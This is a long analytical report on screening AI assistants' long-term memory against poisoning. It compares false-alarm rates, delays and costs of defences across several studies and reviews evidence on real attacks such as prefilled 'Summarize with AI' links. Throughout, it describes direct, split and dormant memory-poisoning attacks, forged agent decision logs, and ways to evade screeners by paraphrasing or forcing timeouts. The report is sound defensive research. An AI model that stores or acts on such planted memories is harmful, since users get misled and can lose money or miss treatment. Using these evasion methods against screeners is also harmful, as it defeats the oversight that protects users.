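In Karunanidhi's LongMemEval test, Aegis refused 0.088% of ordinary exchanges as suspected password or key leaks. None of the refused exchanges came from a session that held the answer to a question, so the refusals did not affect the assistant's score of 86.0% on the 500 questions. This is about what one would expect by chance. If each question depended on one exchange, that rate would spoil fewer than one of the 500 questions on average.

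The user may not want a password stored, but Aegis refused to store any of the exchange, including whatever the user had said about the server or the project. Redacting the suspicious string would have kept the rest.

Aegis also let in all 360 planted false statements, which cut accuracy to 30.0%. A planted entry ranked first among the fetched memories for all 120 questions. The assistant fetched 15 memories per question, and on average 20% of them were planted, the maximum possible, since only three were planted per question.

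Lowering the screener's threshold would not have helped much. Suppose a screener's scores for false statements have the same distribution as its scores for true ones, because nothing in the text distinguishes them. A threshold low enough to flag 80% of the false statements then also flags 80% of the true ones. Recall equals the FPR at every threshold, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. A flagged entry is therefore no more likely to be poisoned than any other, and precision equals the base rate.

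Karunanidhi's result fits this description. If Aegis had treated the 360 planted statements exactly like ordinary conversation, it would have refused 0.088% of them, an expected 0.3 entries, so the most likely number of refusals is zero.

Real scores would probably not be identical. A single language model wrote all the planted exchanges, so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognise that model's style rather than the falsehoods. That would raise recall on this test, but an attacker could evade the classifier by using another model or writing the sentences by hand.

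### The cost of trusting only some sources

Even if a memory's text gives no sign of an attack, its source might. Karunanidhi tried using the source at retrieval, where Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and a trust score. The trust score is 0.7 for ordinary conversation and 0 for content from an untrusted channel.

Aegis's default weights are 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. A memory from ordinary conversation has a trust score of 0.7, so it gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which offsets a similarity deficit of 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted entries reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar than the real evidence, so they still ranked higher. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

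Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust. The bonus rose to 0.245, enough to make up for a similarity deficit of 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

To measure the effect on accuracy without an attack, Karunanidhi planted nothing and marked the exchanges that contained the answers as untrusted. The assistant scored 85.8% when it ignored the trust labels and 4.2% (5 of 120 questions) with the stronger weighting. With that weighting, no memory containing the evidence reached the model for any question, and the assistant said it didn't know in 96% of its answers.

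Few assistants will get all their important information from untrusted sources, so 4.2% is a worst case. Karunanidhi argues that the loss should be proportional, so an assistant that gets 10% of its evidence from such sources would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That loss is far larger than any Bhowmik's experiment found or could have missed. A write-time screener that rejected everything from untrusted sources would lose the same answers and would also permanently discard the evidence.

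In another test, Karunanidhi marked about 19% of the harmless material as untrusted, but none of the answers. The stronger weighting then raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi notes that part of this gain came from hiding harmless but distracting material. The same setting can therefore look very good or very bad, depending on whether the useful memories come from trusted sources.

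### Screeners that reject nearly everything

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a screener that rejected every candidate memory. Their agent answers clinicians' questions about patients by writing code to search medical records, and it saves past questions and solutions as examples. The attacker tries to make it save a rule such as "refer patient A to patient B", so that later questions about patient A return patient B's records.

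The defence gives each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code looks safe, whether it is relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct according to the dataset. The last check is unrealistic for a deployed assistant, which wouldn't have the correct answer to compare with.

When GPT-4o-mini was both the agent and its guard, all 23 candidate entries scored 0.4 or less and the defence rejected every one, leaving memory empty. This protected the memory from poisoning but made it useless. Only two of the entries matched the attack queries in the evaluation, and Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that the defence also rejected harmless entries.

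Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake. It accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned and 28 harmless, and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0. The 69 rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have given the same result. No threshold could have separated the accepted poisoned entries from the harmless ones, because their scores were identical.

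Both runs used a set of 101 attack queries, so neither gives a false positive rate for ordinary use. They show how much a screener's behaviour can depend on the model behind it. If a developer chose a threshold with one model and later switched to the other, the agent's memory could go from empty to heavily poisoned.

Rejecting harmless entries can also make attacks easier. In the same paper, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini when memory started empty, but about 7% of the time when it already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The agent retrieves the entries most similar to the question, so legitimate entries compete with poisoned ones. A screener that missed some poison and rejected many legitimate entries would remove much of that competition. The test used only one pair of patients and a simple measure of similarity.

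*MemPoison* tested the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT with larger stores. Increasing the history from 50 to 500 records reduced the share of corrupted answers by 11 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy without an attack also fell, by 1 to 8 points, because the extra records crowded out useful memories as well as poisoned ones.

### The defences in *MemPoison*

*MemPoison* tests defences on 1,227 cases, with ten language models and three ways of storing memories. It uses three kinds of attack. A direct attack puts the harmful content in one record, such as a false address for a server. A split attack spreads the content over several records that each look harmless. A dormant attack stores an instruction, such as copying an outsider on the month-end report, that matters only in a later situation. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when there was no attack, and the share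 of answers that matched the attacker's aim when there was one.

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Corrupted, all attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Novelty filter | 94.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 93.3% | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
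| Language model as judge | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Input moderation | 93.6% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Memory sanitization | 93.0% | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Combination | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check compares a new record with trusted memories and rejects it if it seems to overwrite them. The novelty filter rejects records with many unfamiliar words or addresses. The combination uses both and also gives less weight at retrieval to memories from less trusted sources.

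Every defence except the perplexity filter lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but this column is a poor guide to false alarms. The consistency check and the novelty filter let the harmless background records into memory without checking them, so in the runs without an attack they could not reject a record that a question needed.

The way the researchers set the thresholds suggests that real false alarm rates could be high. For defences with an adjustable threshold, they chose one meant to keep 85% of harmless memories in a separate calibration set. A screener that met this target exactly would have an FPR of 15%. In the running example, it would raise 1.5 million false alarms a day, and a heavy user would lose about three memories a day. That target may be reasonable for comparing defences, but it would be unworkable in a deployed assistant.

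Even so, the write-time defences blocked only about 40% of the direct attacks on average. If they also rejected 15% of harmless records, a rejection would multiply the odds that a record was poisoned by only 2.7. At the penalties assumed earlier, the cost rule requires a multiplier of at least 100 overall and about 5 for outside content. The defences varied widely, and the better ones would have a higher multiplier.

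*MemPoison* also includes a test that would reveal false alarms. The test removes a fact needed for a task from the background records and supplies it later as a legitimate update. An assistant whose screener rejects the update can't complete the task, so every false alarm on a needed fact should lower the score.

The control that rejects every write got 2.2% of these tasks right. Under attack, 3.7% of its answers matched the attacker's aim even though its memory held no poison. These matches must be coincidence or errors in the automatic grading. So a corruption rate of 3% or 4%, like the combination's 3.9% on direct attacks, may be close to the lowest this test can show.

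### What these tests leave out

The harmless material in Bhowmik's and Karunanidhi's experiments consists of conversations. Web pages, tool outputs and standing instructions are the most likely to cause false alarms, and conversations contain few of them. In the detector tests described earlier, for example, one classifier flagged most of the outputs of one set of tools. An assistant that also reads email and browses the web therefore probably has a higher false-alarm rate than the 0.4% and 0.088% in these experiments.

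Bhowmik cites a result on AgentDojo, a tool-use benchmark, in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without any attack from 69.0% to 41.5%. The detector was checking text during a task, not entries for long-term memory, but an assistant that saves facts from tool outputs would screen similar text.

The perplexity filter in *MemPoison*, which rejects records that a language model assigns a low probability, had a similar problem. Much of the benchmark concerns office and software work, where harmless records often contain improbable text such as web addresses, server names and settings. Accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 61.3%, and about a third of the answers matched neither the correct response nor the attacker's. The filter barely reduced corruption, because the planted records were mostly fluent sentences. A modified version,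 which also measures how far a record departs from existing memories, brought accuracy back to 93.2% and corruption down to 30.5%.

Another gap is preferences, which make up much of what people want an assistant to remember. None of these four studies used a benchmark built around them, such as PersonaMem or PrefEval. LongMemEval includes 30 preference questions among its 500, and the assistant in Karunanidhi's test answered 76.7% of those 30 correctly. With so few questions and an FPR of 0.088%, the chance that screening would affect any of them is about 3%.

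Preferences may also be harder for a screener to judge than facts, because many are phrased as standing instructions, which can look like attacks. A developer could adapt the update test in *MemPoison* to measure this by sending a few thousand genuine preferences through the screener, each as a new write, and then asking the assistant for something that depends on each one. The share of writes refused would be the FPR, and the later answers would show how much each refusal mattered to the user.

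## Delay and computing cost of checking each write

Screening adds some delay and computation to each write, even if the screener accepts every genuine preference. A single check takes from tens of microseconds for pattern rules to about a second for a language model. Whether the user notices the delay depends mostly on when the check runs.

### Measured times per check

Karunanidhi timed the detectors he could run locally, on a CPU without a GPU. Aegis's first three stages, which use fixed rules, took a median of tens of microseconds per item. The trained classifiers took about 200 milliseconds, thousands of times longer. He advises reading these figures as relative, since another machine would give different ones. He left out the language-model configurations because most of their answers came from a cache of earlier runs, and some of their times included waiting for the provider's rate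 limits.

Gowda timed several write-time checks on an Apple M-series computer, with 200 stored entries and 20 recent questions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for SENTINEL, a screener built from hand-written rules, but doesn't describe the hardware.

| Check | Time per write | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, first three stages | tens of µs | median, CPU |
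| Pattern rules (Gowda) | 0.1 ms | Apple M-series |
| Embedding test (Gowda) | 0.8 ms, or 0.3 ms with approximate search | Apple M-series |
| Embedding test combined with other checks (Gowda) | 2.1 ms | Apple M-series |
| SENTINEL | under 1 ms | hardware not stated |
| Trained classifiers | about 200 ms | median, CPU |
| Language model | about 1 to 2 s | estimate, see below |

The last row is an estimate. Gowda describes a GPT-4o-mini check of the text as 1,000 times slower than the embedding test. Multiplying the embedding test's 0.8 to 2.1 ms by 1,000 gives 0.8 to 2.1 seconds. The calculations below use 1 second.

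A classifier should run faster on a GPU, and *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much. It scores memories at retrieval with a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters, on a machine with eight GPUs. Scoring takes about 0.3 seconds per task, a fifth of the 1.52 seconds that the system adds. The agent retrieves four memories at a time, so each task involves at least four scores, averaging 75 ms or less per memory. The classifiers in Karunanidhi's test are far smaller and should take less time.

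All these figures are medians, means or single measurements, so they don't show how long the slowest checks take. A heavy user with 20 writes a day would have a delay that affects 1% of writes about once every five days. Delay probably varies most for calls to a language model over a network, because they can also wait in the provider's queue.

### What the fastest checks give up

SENTINEL defends against forged reasoning, where an attacker plants false records of an agent's past decisions. In one test, an agent that imports patient data finds a forged note that another system has already validated the data, so it skips validation. SENTINEL scores each entry on five signals, including phrases typical of decision logs, claims of perfect success over many runs, and a claimed number of earlier runs that doesn't match the memory store. Each signal ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.2. SENTINEL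 rejects the entry if the total exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three signals.

Matching phrases and counting entries takes very little computation, and Karamchandani and colleagues chose rules over a language model partly for this reason. In the patient-data tests, SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. It raised no false alarms on 326 harmless records, though by the 3/n rule its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.9%.

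In a test, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased around them. The paper suggests adding a language model as a judge, which would make some writes about a thousand times slower to check.

In Gowda's analysis, pattern matching takes time proportional to the length of the entry multiplied by the number of patterns. A length limit, like the one in Aegis's first stage, therefore also stops an attacker from slowing the screener with very long entries.

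### When the user has to wait

A synchronous check finishes before the write does. Suppose an assistant saves memories while composing its reply, and the screener is a language model that takes 1 second. A user writes, "I am vegetarian. What can I cook tonight?"

1. The assistant drafts the entry "The user is vegetarian" and sends it to the screener.
2. The screener takes 1 second, and the assistant waits.
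3. The system stores the entry, and the assistant writes its reply.

The user gets the recipe a second late. With pattern rules, the delay would be too short to notice.

If the system extracts memories after each exchange, as Mem0 does, and does so in the background, the check delays the write but not the reply. The delay doesn't affect the current conversation, which still contains the remark. The entry matters only in a later session, which will usually start long after the check has finished.

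An asynchronous check lets the write complete first, which leaves a gap:

1. The user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, and the system immediately stores "this blog is a trusted source for citations".
2. The check joins a queue.
3. The user opens a new chat and asks where to read more on the subject. The assistant retrieves the entry and recommends the blog.
4. The check finishes, and the system deletes the entry.

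The risk depends on how long the entry stays available before it is checked. Suppose the user's questions that would retrieve it come at random times, once a day on average. If the check finishes within 1 second, the chance that such a question comes before then is about 1 in 86,000. If the entry waits ten minutes in a queue, the chance is 0.7%. If the developer checks new entries in a nightly batch, an entry waits 12 hours on average, and the chance is roughly 40%.

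Deleting the poisoned entry doesn't undo an answer the assistant has already given. That answer may also have produced a new memory, such as "the user reads this blog for nutrition advice". The new memory comes from the assistant's own conversation and would look harmless to a screener, so the developer would also have to trace and remove anything derived from the poisoned entry.

Quarantine closes the gap because retrieval skips a new entry until the screener has cleared it. In step 3, the assistant would answer without the blog. Harmless memories are also unavailable until they are cleared, but this usually makes no difference, for the reason given above.

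Delay can matter when an entry replaces an older one. If a user mentions a new address and then orders something in another chat before the check finishes, the assistant will use the old address. The system should keep the old entry until the check finishes, because otherwise the assistant would have no address at all. Delay can also matter when several agents share one memory, since one may need what another has just written.

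Checks can also fail or time out, and a system that screens synchronously must then store or reject the entry while the user waits. If it stores the entry unchecked, an attacker can get past the check by slowing the screener down. If it rejects the entry, every timeout on a harmless entry is a false alarm, and timeouts on 0.4% of writes would double the number of false alarms in the running example. A quarantined entry can wait until the check is retried.

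### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap check runs on every write and an expensive one runs on a selected share. If the first check takes time t₁, the second takes t₂, and a share f of writes goes to the second, the mean time is

t₁ + f × t₂

If the rules take 50 µs, the language model takes 1 second and f = 5%, the mean delay is about 50 ms. No write takes 50 ms, because 95% of writes take 50 µs and the other 5% take about 1 second. The median is 50 µs, so reporting only the median would hide the slowest writes, which take 20,000 times as long.

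The user may also wait on more than one exchange in twenty, because one exchange can produce several entries. If an exchange produces three entries and each has an independent 5% chance of going to the language model, the chance that at least one does is 14%.

The main design decision is how to choose the 5%. In one common design, the second check runs only on entries the first has flagged, and the system blocks an entry only if both checks flag it. The cascade's recall is then the first check's recall multiplied by the second's recall on the attacks that reach it, so it can't exceed the first check's recall.

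That limit would be severe with Aegis's injection rules, which flagged 14.4% of the direct injections in Karunanidhi's test. A language model that checked only what the rules flagged would miss the other 85.6%.

The FPRs of the two checks multiply in the same way, which makes this design attractive. If the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless entries and the second wrongly flags 4% of those, the combined FPR is 0.2%. The 4% is close to the FPR of the two language-model judges on NotInject. Their FPR on ordinary text was lower, but the harmless entries that reach the second check would mostly be ones that look suspicious.

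Because attacks are rare, f is almost equal to the first check's FPR. A first check with more false alarms therefore makes the screener slower and more expensive. ProtectAI's classifier, for example, would send two thirds of the τ-bench tool outputs to the language model.

A better first check can also take more time than it saves. If a classifier takes 200 ms on every write, the mean delay rises from 50 ms to 250 ms.

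### Routing by source

Aegis avoids the recall limit because its language model also checks untrusted and shared content that the rules let through, and can flag it. The drawback is that the false alarm rates of the two stages are added together instead of multiplied.

The running example shows how much the selection method matters. Outside content made up 500,000 of the 10 million daily writes in the split by source, which is exactly 5%, and carried 95 of the 100 attacks. A classifier that flags 5% of harmless entries would send the same number of writes to the language model. Akinrele and Gowda's fine-tuned classifier had an average recall of 60% at that FPR on the collection that included NotInject. The table assumes that the language model catches 80% of the attacks it sees:

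| Writes sent to the language model | Number a day | Attacks among them | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Those a classifier flags | about 500,000 | 60 | 48 |
| Those from outside sources | 500,000 | 95 | 76 |

Routing by source catches over 50% more attacks than routing by flag with the same number of language-model calls, and it needs no classifier. This result depends heavily on the invented split, and the advantage would shrink if attackers moved to prefilled links.

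Aegis's 74.1% recall on direct injections includes detections by the language model. In normal use, Aegis routes a private entry with a trusted label to the language model only if the rules flag something, so recall on such entries would be closer to the 14.4% that the rules achieve alone.

A slower check doesn't always help. Karunanidhi labelled all 360 planted falsehoods as untrusted, so Aegis's routing rules should have sent every one to the language model, but Aegis refused none of them.

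### The cost of 10 million checks a day

Ten million writes a day is about 116 a second. The timings above give the total processing time for a check on each one:

| Check on every write | Time per check | Processing time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 50 µs | 8 minutes |
| Embedding test | 0.8 ms | 2.2 hours |
| Classifier on a CPU | 200 ms | 23 days |
| Language model | 1 s | 116 days |

The classifier would keep 23 machines like Karunanidhi's busy around the clock, and the language model would have 116 calls in progress at any moment. Both would need more capacity at busy times. A developer who quarantines new entries needs fewer machines, because the queue can grow during the day and be cleared at night.

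The price of language-model calls depends on the model and changes often. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens for both input and output, and a check uses 400 tokens: 330 for the instructions, 50 for the entry and 20 for the verdict. Each check then costs $0.0004. Checking every write costs $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. Checking 5% of writes costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. At a different price, all these amounts change in proportion.

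Screening a heavy user's 7,300 writes a year costs $2.92, and screening a light user's 130 writes costs 5 cents. Answering a question costs far more than checking a write. Four of Karunanidhi's test runs, with 120 questions each, cost $11.22 in total, or about 2.3 cents per question including the grading. That is the cost of nearly 60 checks, which is in line with the 1.5% of extra tokens that Bhowmik's screen used.

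With routing by source, the language model stops 76 attacks a day for $200, or $2.63 per attack. Using the model to check every write costs another $3,800 a day and stops 4 more attacks, or $950 per additional attack. That may still be worth paying if a missed attack can misdirect a company's invoices, but a developer could probably use the money better elsewhere.

False alarms may also cost more than the checks do. If users spend ten seconds on each of the 40,000 false alarms a day in the running example, they spend 111 hours a day in total. At $36 an hour, that time costs $4,000, as much as the checks.

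The cost of checking writes depends as much on the length of the prompt as on the price per token. A check for contradictions must include the entry's closest stored memories in the prompt. Ten memories of 50 tokens each would raise the total from 400 tokens to 900, and the daily cost for all writes to $9,000.

A cache can reduce computation when many users send the same text. Karunanidhi's test software stores each model reply under a fingerprint of the exact prompt, so repeating a test requires no new model calls. A provider could do the same for a poisoned link that thousands of people click, because every click produces the same prefilled text. This works only if the check reads nothing else, because prompts that include each user's own memories are unlikely to match.

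### Checks at retrieval

A check that runs when the assistant retrieves memories comes between the user's request and the result, so its delay is much harder to hide. Pan and colleagues compared four such defences on the same 100 tasks. Their own defence, DriftGuard, scores each retrieved memory and has a language model rewrite the risky ones. A-MemGuard looks for retrieved memories that conflict with the rest. In the third defence, a language model checks the memories for problems. SMSR varies the retrieved memories and runs the agent again.

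The last column gives the success rate of a simple attack, an explicit instruction added to a memory, on one of their three benchmarks.

| Defence | Added time per task | Added tokens per task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 46.7% |
| DriftGuard | 1.52 s | 986 | 5.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 6.19 s | 2,603 | 10.1% |
| Language model as auditor | 8.53 s | 3,127 | 18.3% |
| SMSR | 17.24 s | 1,842 | 40.2% |

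A user who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would wait an extra 30 seconds a day with DriftGuard and nearly six minutes with SMSR. The slowest defence also gave the least protection. Token counts are a poor guide to delay. SMSR was slower than two defences that used more tokens, probably because its extra runs of the agent take time in other ways. Pan and colleagues chose DriftGuard's threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make its protection figures look better than they should.

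DriftGuard is itself a cascade, and rewriting takes about 80% of its added time, so false alarms can account for much of the delay. If its scoring model wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, independently of each other, 34% of retrievals with four memories would trigger at least one unnecessary rewrite, compared with 1.6% at a false positive rate of 0.4%.

Retrieval checks also take more total time as reads increase, because they run each time the assistant fetches a memory. Gowda compares a check that takes about 2 ms once per write with one that takes time on every query.

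Some methods are too slow to run at retrieval. The most direct way to test whether a memory is changing the agent's behaviour is to neutralise it, run the rest of the task again and compare the results. The agent has to do this separately for each memory. Pan and colleagues found this roughly 20 times slower than DriftGuard, so they ran the comparisons in advance, three times for each memory, and trained the scoring model to predict the results.

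In return for the delay, DriftGuard's scoring model uses the task and everything the agent has done so far. When Pan and colleagues removed the agent's action history, the model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 on one benchmark and from 0.94 to 0.86 on another.

If a retrieval check looks only at the memory's own text, the system can save the verdict and reuse it. It then checks each entry at most once and never checks entries that nobody retrieves, though the user still waits the first time an entry is retrieved. Bhowmik's retrieval filter could work this way, because its input didn't include the question. DriftGuard can't reuse its verdicts, since the same memory may be harmless in one task and risky in another.

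## How often real attacks occur, and what vendors have chosen

A screener's false alarms, delays and extra computation are worth accepting only if attacks happen often enough. The running example assumes 1 write in 100,000 is poisoned. The evidence on real attacks can't confirm or refute that figure, because researchers have mostly counted other things, such as the texts of links and the number of web pages with planted instructions.

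### Fifty prompts in sixty days

The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft, whose security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prefilled prompts that tried to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

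Most of the published examples ask the assistant to remember a website as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones supply whole passages of marketing copy, such as a claim that a company's sales platform can find decision-makers and write emails. Once a memory system has extracted that passage, a screener would see only a product description with no instruction in it. Companies need little skill to do this. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website.

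Microsoft's study counted 50 texts. Calculating a base rate would also require knowing how many people clicked each link, how often the assistant then saved the memory, and how many memories it saved in total over the same 60 days. The study doesn't report any of these numbers, so the table uses invented ones, with the running example's 10 million writes a day, or 600 million in 60 days, as the total.

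| Memories saved per prompt | Poisoned writes in 60 days | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 12 million |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

The same 50 prompts are consistent with all four rows. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.4%, precision would be about 0.002% in the first row and 14% in the last. The running example's base rate corresponds to 120 saved memories per prompt, which is plausible for a link in a popular newsletter but not for a button on a page few people visit.

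The count also misses buttons that people click on web pages, because their links never pass through email. But it includes prompts that no assistant obeyed. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

Microsoft probably has the data for a better estimate. It offers its customers search queries that find these links, and one of the queries lists the users who clicked. The total number of clicks would be much closer to the number of poisoned writes. Someone would still have to check the results, because the queries match any prefilled prompt that contains one of seven words, including "future" and "cite". A link that asks an assistant to summarize an article on the future of farming would match.

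### Planted instructions on web pages

Counts of web pages can give a rate of attacks, but the rate is per page, not per memory write. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 pages in a million. They confirmed 15,387 instructions, some of them found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, and sorted them by purpose. More than half tried to make an AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. Only 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a product, a website or a job applicant, the purpose closest to that of Microsoft's 31 companies. Thirteen tried to extract secrets.

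The 1,521 reputation instructions were on 1,257 pages. Even if all 1,257 had come from the 1.2 billion pages in the main search, that would be only about 1 page in a million. In the running example's split by source, 95 of the 500,000 writes from outside content were poisoned, or 190 in a million. If assistants read web pages at random and saved one memory from each, the assumed rate would be almost 200 times too high.

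However, assistants read pages that a search engine ranks highly or that the user gives them, not a random sample, and an attacker will try to get a planted page into that selection. The study also didn't cover emails or shared documents. The comparison is still a reason to suspect that 1 in 100,000 is too high for most users today.

Many planted instructions also fail. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize web pages that contained such instructions. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Memory systems may be easier to poison than these figures suggest, because a system that saves nearly everything it reads can store a planted claim without obeying any instruction. Most of the systems that Torres and colleagues tested save nearly everything.

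About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Discarding those parts before extracting memories would remove most of the instructions in this sample. The assistant would probably lose few useful memories, since people rarely want it to remember something from a page's hidden comments. Discarding hidden text wouldn't help against a "Summarize with AI" link.

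Google scanned the same public archive of web pages with a cascade much like those described earlier. Pattern matching selected candidates, Google's Gemini model judged their intent, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, and instructions to promote one business over others. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, most of which looked like experiments by individual website owners.

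Google gives no totals, only the 32% rise in malicious instructions mentioned earlier. If detections were independent, the first scan would have needed about 90 detections for that rise to be distinguishable from chance. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary in size between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint's researchers did see the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions they found. This should help defenders, because a screener can easily recognise a known template. But a search for known phrases is more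 likely to find instructions that resemble each other, so the true variety is probably greater.

### Promoters and criminals

Microsoft describes promotional memory poisoning as already widespread. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique and that organisations have time to prepare. Both statements can be true if Microsoft is referring to marketers and Kasabji to criminals.

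Researchers have demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. These demonstrations show that the attack succeeded at least once against the version of each product tested, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts it on ordinary users.

The type of attacker affects the threshold as well as the base rate, because a biased recommendation usually does less harm than a false bank account. Suppose that 99 of every 100 poisoned writes are promotional, with a loss of 100 units for each one missed, and the other is criminal, with a loss of 10,000 if missed. The average loss per miss is then 199, which is below the 500 at which the running example's screener breaks even, so screening every write would do more harm than good. Screening only payees, addresses and contacts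 could still be worthwhile, because just over half of the harm would come from those entries.

Promotional memories can do serious harm, however. Microsoft's examples include health and finance sites, where a biased recommendation could cost someone their savings or delay treatment. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative may trust a stranger's comment there too. Comments with planted instructions seem to be rare so far, since users had written only 1.8% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main search.

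The security staff IT Pro interviewed expect criminals to adopt the technique. Some expect poison that arrives in small pieces over many interactions, or that stays dormant until a particular task. These are forecasts, but most of the defences in *MemPoison* handled similar split and dormant attacks worse than direct ones.

### How many memories assistants save

Calculating the base rate also requires the total number of writes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the company has to maintain ChatGPT memory for hundreds of millions of people, and studies of donated histories give the number of memories per person. Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of the number of writes to ChatGPT's older system of saved memories.

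The 80 users in Dash and colleagues' study saved at most about 130 memories a year each. At that rate, ChatGPT would save about 70 million memories a day for 200 million users. The 1,057 users in Zaman and Hoque's study averaged 6.7 memories, and 291 of them had none, possibly because some had switched the feature off. If their histories covered about a year on average, ChatGPT would save about 4 million memories a day for 200 million such users. The running example's 10 million a day is between these two estimates.

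The estimate is rough. Both studies recruited paid volunteers and excluded people who had rarely used ChatGPT, so they probably overstate the average. The estimate also describes a system that OpenAI is replacing.

ChatGPT's older memory system saved separate entries during a conversation. In the new one, which OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process combines what it learns from many conversations into one memory state. OpenAI says it built the new system to keep memory up to date and correct and to make it scale.

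This change makes it harder to define a write. A screener could check each conversation before the synthesis or check the finished text. In the finished text, the claim about the trusted blog might appear in the same paragraph as the user's diet and job, with nothing to show that it came from a link. A false alarm would also do more damage if it blocked the whole paragraph. Checking conversations first avoids both problems, but the screener has to read far more text.

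### What Microsoft and OpenAI say they do

Microsoft lists four protections for Copilot and its Azure AI services:

- prompt filtering, which blocks known patterns of prompt injection;
- content separation, which distinguishes the user's instructions from external content;
- memory controls, which let users see and delete stored memories;
- continuous monitoring for new kinds of attack.

Microsoft gives no recall, false positive rate or delay for any of its defences. Its only evidence that they work is its own statement that, in multiple cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It doesn't say how many cases it tried or how many attacks still worked, so no one can calculate recall from this.

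Content separation has the same gap as source labels, because a prompt prefilled by a link arrives in the user's turn. The assistant could close this gap by recording which prompts arrived through links and saving memories from them only if the user agrees. Legitimate requests to remember something probably arrive this way very rarely, so the rule should cause few false alarms. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot does this.

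According to OpenAI's documentation, as Dash and colleagues quote it, ChatGPT can save a memory when the user asks, and can also save details that might be useful later without being asked. OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. This training is in effect a write-time filter, though its purpose is privacy, not security.

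Dash and colleagues provide an outside check on OpenAI's filter. They had GPT-4o label 2,050 stored memories, and 7%, or about 140, contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, mainly health. Users had explicitly requested only 84 of the 2,050, so even if all 84 were sensitive, at least about 60 entries broke OpenAI's rule against saving such data unless the user asks. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The filter's recall also can't be calculated from this study, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sensitive remarks ChatGPT declined to save.

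Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that ChatGPT doesn't always display a notice when it saves a memory. They don't say how often the notice was missing, and they couldn't have determined this from their donated histories. A user who relied on the notices to spot planted memories would therefore miss some, even if they read every notice.

Both companies let users review what the assistant remembers. In Copilot, the list of saved memories is several menus deep in the settings. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, users of the new ChatGPT system can read and correct a summary of what it knows about them. They can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer, and edit or delete it.

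That last feature has an advantage over a list in the settings because it shows a memory when it is having an effect. Someone who wonders why ChatGPT recommended a blog can find the entry that caused it. The feature can also expose false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists. But it works only if the user is suspicious enough to look, and a poisoned answer may seem reasonable.

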